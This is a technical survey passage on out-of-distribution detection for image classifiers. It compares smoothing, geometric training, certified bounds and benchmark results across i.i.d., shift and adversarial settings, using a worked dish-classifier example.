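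Suppose t is 2 and λ is 0.05. An image with a median of 5 and a spread of 0.1 gets a final score of 2 + 3 × 1.5, or 6.5. An image with the same median and a spread of 1 gets 2 + 3 × 1.05, or 5.15. An image with a median of 1, which is below t, keeps its score of 1 however small its spread. If the bonus were not limited to medians above t, it would also go to OOD images whose scores are steadily low.

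The amount of noise determines the balance between robustness and ordinary detection. The table gives AUROCs for ROSS applied to GEN, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Noise is measured by its standard deviation on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

| Noise | Unaltered | ID altered, 2/255 | OOD altered, 2/255 | ID altered, 8/255 | OOD altered, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 79.3% | 77.7% | 44.8% | 18.9% |
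| 0.05 | 89.6% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 54.9% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.8% | 50.5% |

At the noise level of 0.1 that Stoica and colleagues recommend, ROSS's AUROC fell from about 79% at 2/255 to 57% and 54% in the two attack directions at 8/255. GEN without smoothing had 26.0% and 3.5% at 8/255, so ROSS was a large improvement but only slightly better than chance. On CIFAR-100, ROSS's AUROC at 8/255 was about 44% in both directions.

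The table also shows that raising the noise from 0.025 to 0.1 lowers the AUROC for unaltered images by 6.5 points. The extra computation adds little time because a graphics processor can score the copies together. ROSS took 11.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 9.6 for the softmax baseline.

These figures come from attacks on the unsmoothed score. Stoica and colleagues argue that its gradients are more useful to an attacker than gradients averaged over random noise. When they attacked ROSS directly at 4/255, using only five copies, its AUROC was about three points higher than under the attack on the unsmoothed score. They also attacked in-distribution and out-of-distribution images in separate tests, and an attack on both at once would be harder to withstand.

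ROSS's FPR95 rose from 45.8% to 88.3% when an attack altered only the ID images. This can happen only if the threshold moves to keep accepting 95% of the altered ID images. A deployed detector would keep its threshold, so the same attack would cause false alarms instead of missed detections.

### Geometric training

Another approach is to train the network to arrange its features so that a distance score remains reliable under attack. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) do this with a method called SaGD, which maps the features into two spaces during training. The first is a sphere, where each class is packed around its own centre and the centres are far apart. The second is hyperbolic space, a curved geometry suited to categories that divide into subcategories. The detector then uses the nearest-neighbour score.

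SaGD also uses adversarial training, but only on ID images, so it needs no outliers. Adversarial training can make the loss change sharply when the weights change slightly, which makes good weights hard to find. SaGD therefore searches for weights where the loss stays low even if they change slightly.

On CIFAR-10, SaGD had an AUROC of 95.8% on unaltered images and 94.7% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 94.2% and 79.6% for ATD. Removing adversarial training lowered SaGD's average AUROC over unaltered images and five attacks from 94.8% to 80.4%, while removing the search for flatter loss lowered it only to 94.5%. Together, the two techniques reduced AUROC on unaltered images only slightly, from 96.1% to 95.8%.

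These are by far the best results under attack, but they don't show that SaGD can withstand an attack on its detection score. Li, Chang and Chen used standard attacks on classifiers and describe no attack on SaGD's distance score. On CIFAR-100, SaGD's AUROC was 88.1% under PGD, higher than the 87.3% on unaltered images. A worst-case attack on the detector can't raise its AUROC, because leaving every image unchanged is always within the attack's budget.

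This is even clearer in one variant, where Li, Chang and Chen used PGD to alter the training images. The resulting detector had an AUROC of 60.3% on unaltered images and 95.2% under a one-step attack. It may have learned to respond to traces of the attack, and an attacker who targeted the detector could avoid leaving them.

### Certified bounds

If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certificate rules this out for a particular image by proving a limit on the score of every altered version of it within the perturbation budget. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robustness, and certificates give a lower bound.

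Interval bound propagation computes such a limit by replacing each number in the network with a range. Suppose an OOD image has only two colour values, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and the budget is 0.1. A small network computes

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

g = −0.8 − 2a − b

where a higher g means more like the training data.

| Quantity | Unaltered | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
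| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| a | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| g | −1.6 | −2.2 | −1.0 |

The upper bound on g uses the lower bounds on a and b, because both have negative weights. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−g)) turns g into a probability that the image is ID. That probability is 17% for the unaltered image and can't exceed 27% after any permitted change. If the detector accepts only images with a probability of at least 50%, it will reject every permitted version of this one.

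The bound is looser than necessary because no image can give both the lowest a, which requires x₂ to be 0.3, and the lowest b, which requires x₂ to be 0.1. The highest g for any permitted image is −1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 23%. In a deep network, the bound can get looser with each layer until it is useless.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduces GOOD, a training method that computes an upper limit on the classifier's confidence around each outlier and adjusts the weights to lower that limit. In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier receives a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of its classes. GOOD guarantees that the classifier's confidence in every class stays below 22.7% when each colour value changes by at most 0.01, or about 2.5/255. An ordinary network trained with outlier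 exposure had low confidence on the original photograph but became overconfident after an attack limited to changes of the same size.

Training with GOOD can worsen detection on unaltered images. Some of the training outliers show objects from CIFAR-10's own classes, and forcing low confidence on everything near them also lowers the network's confidence on real ID images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore apply the full bound only to a chosen share of the outliers, those with the lowest bounds. A larger share improves the guarantee but worsens detection on unaltered images.

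They reported almost no loss in classification accuracy. A year later, the same three researchers described GOOD's 91% on CIFAR-10 as far below the state of the art. The bounds are tight only in fairly shallow networks, which limits the accuracy of any classifier trained this way. In that later paper, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid the problem by certifying a separate network. Their method, ProoD, combines an ordinary classifier for K classes with a certified discriminator, which estimates the probability p(ID | x) that the input is ID:

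p(y | x) = p(y | x, ID) · p(ID | x) + (1/K) · (1 − p(ID | x))

If the discriminator considers an input OOD, the formula spreads the probability almost evenly over the classes. Since the classifier's own probability p(y | x, ID) can't exceed 1, the combined confidence is at most

(1 − 1/K) · max p(ID | x′) + 1/K

where the maximum is over all permitted versions x′. With ten classes and the 27% limit from the example, this is 0.9 × 0.27 + 0.1, or 34%. An attacker could make the classifier completely certain that a selfie is ramen without raising the combined confidence above 34%.

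The classifier can be any network because only the discriminator needs a certificate. Meinke and colleagues report almost no loss in accuracy or ordinary OOD detection. They must still balance ordinary detection against the guarantee by adding a constant to the discriminator's output. In the small example, adding 2 to g would raise the guaranteed limit on the combined confidence from 34% to 76%.

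GOOD and ProoD defend only against altered OOD inputs. Meinke and colleagues deliberately excluded altered ID inputs because making a classifier robust to them reduces its accuracy on unaltered inputs.

The owners can compute a certificate for each selfie in their test set, but not for a selfie that somebody altered before uploading, because they never receive the original. The share of test selfies with a certificate estimates the share among new selfies from the same source.

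### Detecting and classifying altered inputs

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that, if computing time doesn't matter, rejecting altered images instead of labelling them correctly can at most double the size of the alterations a model can withstand.

Tramèr considers altered ID inputs. A detector and classifier together succeed on a photograph x with label y if they accept x and label it y, and if they either reject or correctly label every version within distance ε. From such a system, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never abstains and succeeds on the same photographs within distance ε/2:

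1. Give the altered photograph x̂ to the detector. If the detector accepts it, return the classifier's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search within distance ε/2 of x̂ for any image x′ that the detector accepts, and return the label of x′. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, producing x̂. The search in step 2 then succeeds, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may return a different image x′, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε of x. The original system correctly labels every image it accepts within ε of x, so the new classifier returns the right label.

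The reverse construction turns a classifier that is robust within ε/2 into a detector that is robust within ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. If the detector accepts an altered photograph, the classifier gives the same label to that photograph, the original and the point halfway between them, so the label is correct. The detector also rejects unaltered photographs on which the classifier isn't robust, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

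Developers can use the theorem to check surprising results. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best known classifier without extra training data had about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, for example, implied a robust accuracy of at least 81% at 10/255, where the best classifier had 59%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

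Certified results fit the theorem closely. One certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, and one certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

The theorem doesn't prove that any of the 12 detectors fails. The constructed classifier has to search for an accepted image within a given distance. This search is intractable for a deep network, so a good detector could exist even if no corresponding classifier is practical. Tramèr considers this unlikely to explain the results, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

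The proof also needs a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which the size of a pasted patch doesn't. A small patch in the top left corner followed by one in the bottom right makes a change that no single small patch could. Because the theorem covers only ID inputs, it does not imply that rejecting altered selfies is as hard as classifying altered dishes. So ProoD's guarantee for OOD inputs doesn't conflict with it.

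### Inputs outside the budget

Pasting noodles over a betting advertisement can change some colour values by nearly their full range, so neither a failed attack at ε = 8/255 nor a certificate for that bound shows whether the detector would reject the edited image. Raising ε enough to cover this edit would also let the attacker turn a selfie into a photograph of ramen, which the detector should accept.

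Lorenz and colleagues included one attack that did not limit the size of each change. It visibly altered a randomly placed square covering about 7% of an ImageNet picture. SCALE's AUROC against these pictures was 6.9% on the ResNet-50. But this test, too, covered only one kind of change, and the attack targeted the classifier rather than the detector.

ProoD has a second guarantee for inputs very far from the training data. Standard networks grow more confident as inputs move away without limit in almost any direction, and ProoD provably avoids this. The guarantee matters little in practice for photographs, because their colour values must stay between 0 and 255.

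An attacker who can choose the starting image may not need to alter it. Li, Chang and Chen measured an FPR95 of 27.5% for ATD on unaltered OOD images with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, so an attacker drawing from the same images would need about four attempts on average to get one accepted. Rejectron's guarantee holds however much the attacker alters the inputs, but it applies only to whole batches.

The owners can still test a wider threat model that fits their spammer. They could ask testers to get a betting advertisement accepted by any means that leaves the site's name legible, and allow them as many attempts as a real account would have. Each success would prove a weakness. If the testers failed, the owners would know only that those testers had not found a way through in that many attempts.

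## Comparing one detector's results across the three settings

A detector can have an AUROC of 90% in i.i.d., shift and adversarial tests, but the figure measures something different in each. People who compare or average these figures to choose a detector can easily pick the wrong one.

### Three quantities called AUROC

Let s be the detection score. In the i.i.d. setting, researchers compare a random input X₊ that the classifier labels correctly with a random input X₋ that it mislabels, both from P:

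AUROC = Pr[s(X₊) > s(X₋)]

This is an average over P, so a larger test set brings the estimate closer to the value in use.

In the shift setting, they compare a random input X from P with a random input Zⱼ from each of k OOD datasets:

AUROC = (1/k) Σⱼ Pr[s(X) > s(Zⱼ)]

The average AUROC depends on which datasets the researchers chose. If five datasets have AUROCs of 96%, 95%, 94%, 93% and 72%, the average is 90%. Without the last dataset, it is 94.5%. Each dataset counts equally, however many images it contains.

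In the adversarial setting, an attacker replaces both images with their most harmful permitted versions:

AUROC = Pr[min s(X + δ) > max s(Z + δ′)]

The minimum and maximum are over all changes within the budget, so the figure from any actual search is only an upper limit.

On the same ID and OOD images, a detector's true adversarial AUROC can't exceed its shifted AUROC. Its i.i.d. AUROC can be higher or lower than either, because in that setting the detector has to reject misclassified dishes rather than selfies.

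| Setting | Data held out | A correct rejection | Statistic reported | Claim a good result permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.i.d. | labelled inputs from P | an input that the classifier mislabels | error rate among accepted inputs at a stated coverage, or AUROC for correct answers against mistakes | answers will have about this error rate while inputs still come from P |
| Shift | inputs from P, and OOD datasets kept out of fitting and tuning | an input that is OOD by the owners' definition | AUROC and missed detections for each OOD dataset, with one threshold for all | the detector catches about this share of inputs from these sources |
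| Adversarial | inputs from P, OOD inputs and a threat model | any permitted version of an OOD input, or an altered ID input that the classifier mislabels | the same figures for the worst versions found, with the budget | the attacks tried did no more damage than this; with a certificate, no permitted attack can |

### Mistakes, covariate shift and new classes

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) introduced FD-Shifts, a benchmark that tests scores from several research fields on the same task, detecting a classifier's mistakes. They trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on six image datasets. The test inputs were fresh images from the training distribution, unfamiliar members of known classes (such as a new breed), corrupted images and images of new classes. In the new-class tests, they left out misclassified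 in-distribution images to keep them from affecting the comparison.

The table gives the AURC, the average error rate among accepted predictions over all coverages, for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100. Lower is better. Both scores have a high AURC on new classes because every answer on a new class counts as a mistake.

| Test inputs | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
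| same distribution | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| unfamiliar members of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| new classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Across the six datasets, softmax confidence was best or close to best on every i.i.d. test and every covariate shift, either plain or averaged over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off. Scores designed for OOD detection did better only on new classes, and even there the Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax confidence on house numbers. Averaging can also make softmax confidence much worse, as on one shifted set of medical images, where it raised a vision transformer's AURC from 6.3% to 30.4%.

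Jaeger and colleagues preferred the AURC to the AUROC because some methods change the classifier as well as the score. ConfidNet trains an extra part of the network to estimate confidence, and its developers had reported a higher AUROC for detecting mistakes on CIFAR-100 than averaged softmax confidence. The FD-Shifts experiments confirmed this, but averaging also made the classifier more accurate and gave a better (lower) AURC, 6.7% against 7.3% for ConfidNet. AUROCs are therefore hard to compare between classifiers even on i.i.d. inputs, because each classifier makes different mistakes for the detector to find.

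Rounding error can also make softmax confidence look worse than it is. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many top probabilities to exactly 1, so the detector can't rank those images against each other. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting mistakes from 85.9% to 94.9%. Developers should switch to 64-bit arithmetic before concluding that another score beats the softmax baseline.

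The 2025 successor to FD-Shifts, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, covers 22 scores, including many newer ones. It uses four training datasets and sorts six OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space. For each group, it lists every score that is statistically indistinguishable from the best.

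Softmax confidence and similar scores still did best at detecting mistakes on i.i.d. inputs, for both convolutional networks and fine-tuned vision transformers. On OOD datasets, the best scores depended on the network and on how far the dataset was from the training data. For convolutional networks, the energy score and the largest logit did best on near datasets, while scores based on the position of an input's features relative to the class means or decision boundaries did best on far ones. For vision transformers, no family of scores did best on near datasets. On mid and far datasets, the best were mostly scores that measure how poorly the main directions of variation in the training features reproduce an input's features.

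In these results, the best detector depends on the kind of failure and the network. They don't overturn the FD-Shifts result for covariate shift, because the newer benchmark includes no corrupted images or unfamiliar members of known classes.

It also offers a way to choose scores without OOD data. The method measures how tightly the training features cluster by class and how well the clusters align with the last layer's weights, then predicts a shortlist of about eight scores. When the method was fitted on one convolutional architecture and applied to another, the gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice. But this comparison assumes developers can pick the best of the eight. A random shortlist of the same size would have reduced the gap by 30% to 61%, and on ImageNet networks and fine-tuned vision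 transformers it did about as well as the predicted one.

### Natural, synthetic and attacked images

Neither of those benchmarks includes attacks. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) introduced one that does, BROAD, which uses ImageNet as the ID data. Its twelve datasets contain new classes, severely corrupted images, output from two image generators, photographs showing two known classes at once, and images altered by attacks. The attacks were PGD and the stronger AutoAttack collection, with a budget of about 13/255. They were designed to fool a classifier, either the one under test or a different network, and none targeted a detector.

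The table gives AUROCs for a vision transformer. The mistakes column compares correctly classified ImageNet images with misclassified ones, while the other columns compare ordinary ImageNet images with shifted or altered ones.

| Score | I.i.d. mistakes | New classes | Corrupted | Synthetic | Two known classes | Attacks on a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.2% | 90.6% | 78.6% | 64.8% | 71.9% | 58.5% |
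| Energy | 78.4% | 95.5% | 83.8% | 65.9% | 71.3% | 59.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 74.9% | 97.4% | 83.3% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 74.8% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 54.9% | 89.2% | 95.6% | 72.5% | 26.1% | 85.6% |

The Mahalanobis distance over all layers was the best of the four on corrupted, synthetic and attacked images, but it was little better than chance at finding mistakes. It usually rated photographs of two known classes as more like the training data than it did ordinary photographs. Averaged over the five kinds of shift, the last-layer version was the best single score on the vision transformer but the third-worst on a ResNet-50.

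An average over attacks can hide very different results. When the attacks targeted the ResNet-50 itself, the energy score had an AUROC of 18.5% against PGD and 84.5% against AutoAttack. PGD makes the classifier highly confident, which also raises the energy score.

Whether a poor result counts as a failure can depend on what the detector is meant to reject. The ResNet-50 correctly labelled 88.6% of the pictures generated by BigGAN, compared with 74.2% of real ImageNet photographs. Softmax confidence distinguished the generated pictures from real ones with an AUROC of only 41.4%. That is a failure if the detector is meant to exclude synthetic images, but a detector meant to catch the classifier's mistakes should accept most of these pictures.

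Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that scores good at detecting corrupted or attacked images also tended to be good at detecting the mistakes those changes caused. They suggest that developers may not have to choose between the two aims. For corruptions, however, this may be largely because the test was so severe. Under three of the four corruptions, the ResNet-50 labelled only 6% to 16% of images correctly, so detecting corrupted images was nearly the same task as detecting mistakes.

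*TASTE* reports an even larger difference between natural and attacked images, using a ResNet-50 on five natural OOD datasets and ten sets of attacked images. ViM, which combines the logits with the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training features, had the best AUROC on natural images, 94.3%, but only 37.6% on attacked ones. SCOPED, a score based on an image-generating model, had the best AUROC on attacked images, 78.7%, but 47.9% on natural ones. The Mahalanobis distance was the most consistent of the older scores, with 92.6% on natural images and 67.9% on attacked ones.

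The paper's own score measures how strongly the classifier responds when an image changes in the direction of more typical images. Its best version reached 84.9% on natural images and 77.4% on attacked ones, and had the highest overall average. That average covers ten sets of attacked images and five natural datasets, so attacks get two thirds of the weight. If the two groups are weighted equally, the score's lead over the Mahalanobis distance shrinks from 3.8 points to 0.9. ViM would be a better choice where no attacks are expected.

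These attacks also targeted the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the TASTE score's AUROC rose from 47.9% to 86.1% as AutoAttack's budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255. Under a worst-case attack on the detector, AUROC could not rise with the budget, so these results do not measure the detector's worst-case performance.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors tuned to detect new classes also work on other shifts. The researchers tuned 21 post-hoc detectors on an ImageNet ResNet-50 using the usual OpenOOD procedure, then tested them without retuning on eight further image sets. These sets contained corrupted images, images in other styles, newly collected photographs, and synthetic, two-class and attacked images of the kinds in BROAD. The detectors were supposed to reject all of these images,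 the reverse of the full-spectrum convention.

The rankings differed considerably between new classes and the other shifts. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before softmax, was twelfth on new classes but first on the other shifts, and plain softmax confidence rose from seventeenth to tenth. Mondal and colleagues' own method, PLF, was first on new classes and second on the other shifts. Its average AUROC was 89.0% on new classes but only 71.2% on the other shifts, so even a highly ranked method makes many errors there.

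These studies support using softmax confidence to detect mistakes on i.i.d. inputs. For inputs from new classes, they support choosing among logit, distance and feature-shaping scores after testing them on the network in question. The Mahalanobis distance often detects attacks on the classifier better than logit scores do. This is useful only against attackers who ignore the detector, because Azizmalayeri and colleagues defeated it completely by attacking the Mahalanobis score directly.

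### A report on two detectors

Suppose the owners of the dish classifier compare detector A, which uses softmax confidence, with detector B, which uses the distance to the nearest class in feature space. They set each threshold to reject 5% of held-out dish photographs. The figures in this table are invented.

| Test | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| classifier's mistakes on known dishes: share rejected | 40% | 12% |
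| selfies: share accepted | 35% | 10% |
| new dishes: share accepted | 60% | 50% |
| last month's betting advertisements: share accepted | 45% | 8% |
| advertisements altered to get past the detector: share accepted | 80% | 97% |

If the service receives only the ten known dishes, the owners should choose A. On a day with 100,000 photographs and 5,000 mistakes, both detectors let 95,000 answers through. Of these, 3,000 (3.2%) are wrong with A and 4,400 (4.6%) with B.

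Now suppose the uploads include 1,000 selfies and 1,000 new dishes. B accepts 600 of these 2,000 photographs and A accepts 950, so B is the better OOD detector. But the classifier also mislabels 4,900 of the other 98,000 photographs, and B accepts 4,312 of those, compared with 2,940 for A. B therefore prevents 350 more OOD errors than A but lets through 1,372 more ordinary ones. B is the better choice only if labelling a selfie or a new dish as a known dish is at least about four times as bad as confusing two known dishes.

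B looks far better than A on last month's advertisements, but that sample represents only spammers who won't adapt. If spammers do adapt, A accepts fewer advertisements than B, but it still accepts 80%, which is far too many. Neither detector would be an adequate defence on its own, so the owners might have a person approve pictures from new accounts before the app displays them.

### Combining detectors

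The owners could run both detectors and reject a photograph if either one rejects it. If the false alarms are independent, the pair accepts 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of ID inputs and rejects 9.75%. On a day with 100,000 dishes, the pair would reject 9,750 instead of 5,000. Five independent detectors, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would reject 22.6%.

Detectors that use the same network are seldom independent. Two detectors that each reject 5% of ID inputs will together reject between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. The owners can measure the combined rate on held-out dishes, or they can set each detector to 2.5%, which keeps the combined rate at or below 5% whatever the overlap.

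Using both detectors reduces missed detections when they miss different inputs. At the original thresholds, A accepts 35% of selfies and B accepts 10%, so the pair would accept 3.5% if their misses were independent. If B misses only selfies that A also misses, the pair accepts 10%, the same as B alone. Stricter limits on false alarms would raise these acceptance rates, so the owners have to repeat the test at the new thresholds.

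A detector can also combine the scores before setting a single threshold. Guille-Escuret and colleagues computed several scores for held-out ImageNet images that the classifier labelled correctly, then fitted a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the scores jointly. An image's combined score is the logarithm of the mixture's density at that image's individual scores, so the detector rejects unusual combinations of scores as well as unusually low ones.

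For example, suppose two scores each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ID images, with a correlation of 0.9. A 5% threshold on either score is about −1.64, so an image with scores of 1.5 and −1.5 passes both. But a joint model would reject this image, because its scores differ by 3, and the difference between the scores on ID images has mean 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.45. The image is almost seven standard deviations from that mean.

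The mixture that required the least computation in the study combined the largest logit with the four scores in the BROAD table. On the vision transformer, it added 25% to the computing time and had an average AUROC of 82.7% over the five kinds of shift, compared with 77.6% for the best single score. It was at most seven points below the best of the four scores in every column of that table, while each of the four was at least 14 points below the best in some column. On the ResNet-50, its average AUROC was only 0.3 points higher than that of the best single score.

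The mixture was also worse than softmax confidence at finding i.i.d. mistakes, with an AUROC of 85.8% against 89.2% on the vision transformer and 79.2% against 86.3% on the ResNet-50. For owners who expect only known dishes, adding the other scores would make the accepted answers less accurate.

That study included no attacks on the mixture itself, so its results don't show how well the mixture would work against someone who knew about it. A simpler rule is to reject a photograph if either detector does. If both thresholds stay the same, a spammer then has to find a picture that passes both detectors, which is at least as hard as passing either one. A restaurant that wants the service to refuse a rival's photographs has an easier task, because it needs to trigger only one detector.
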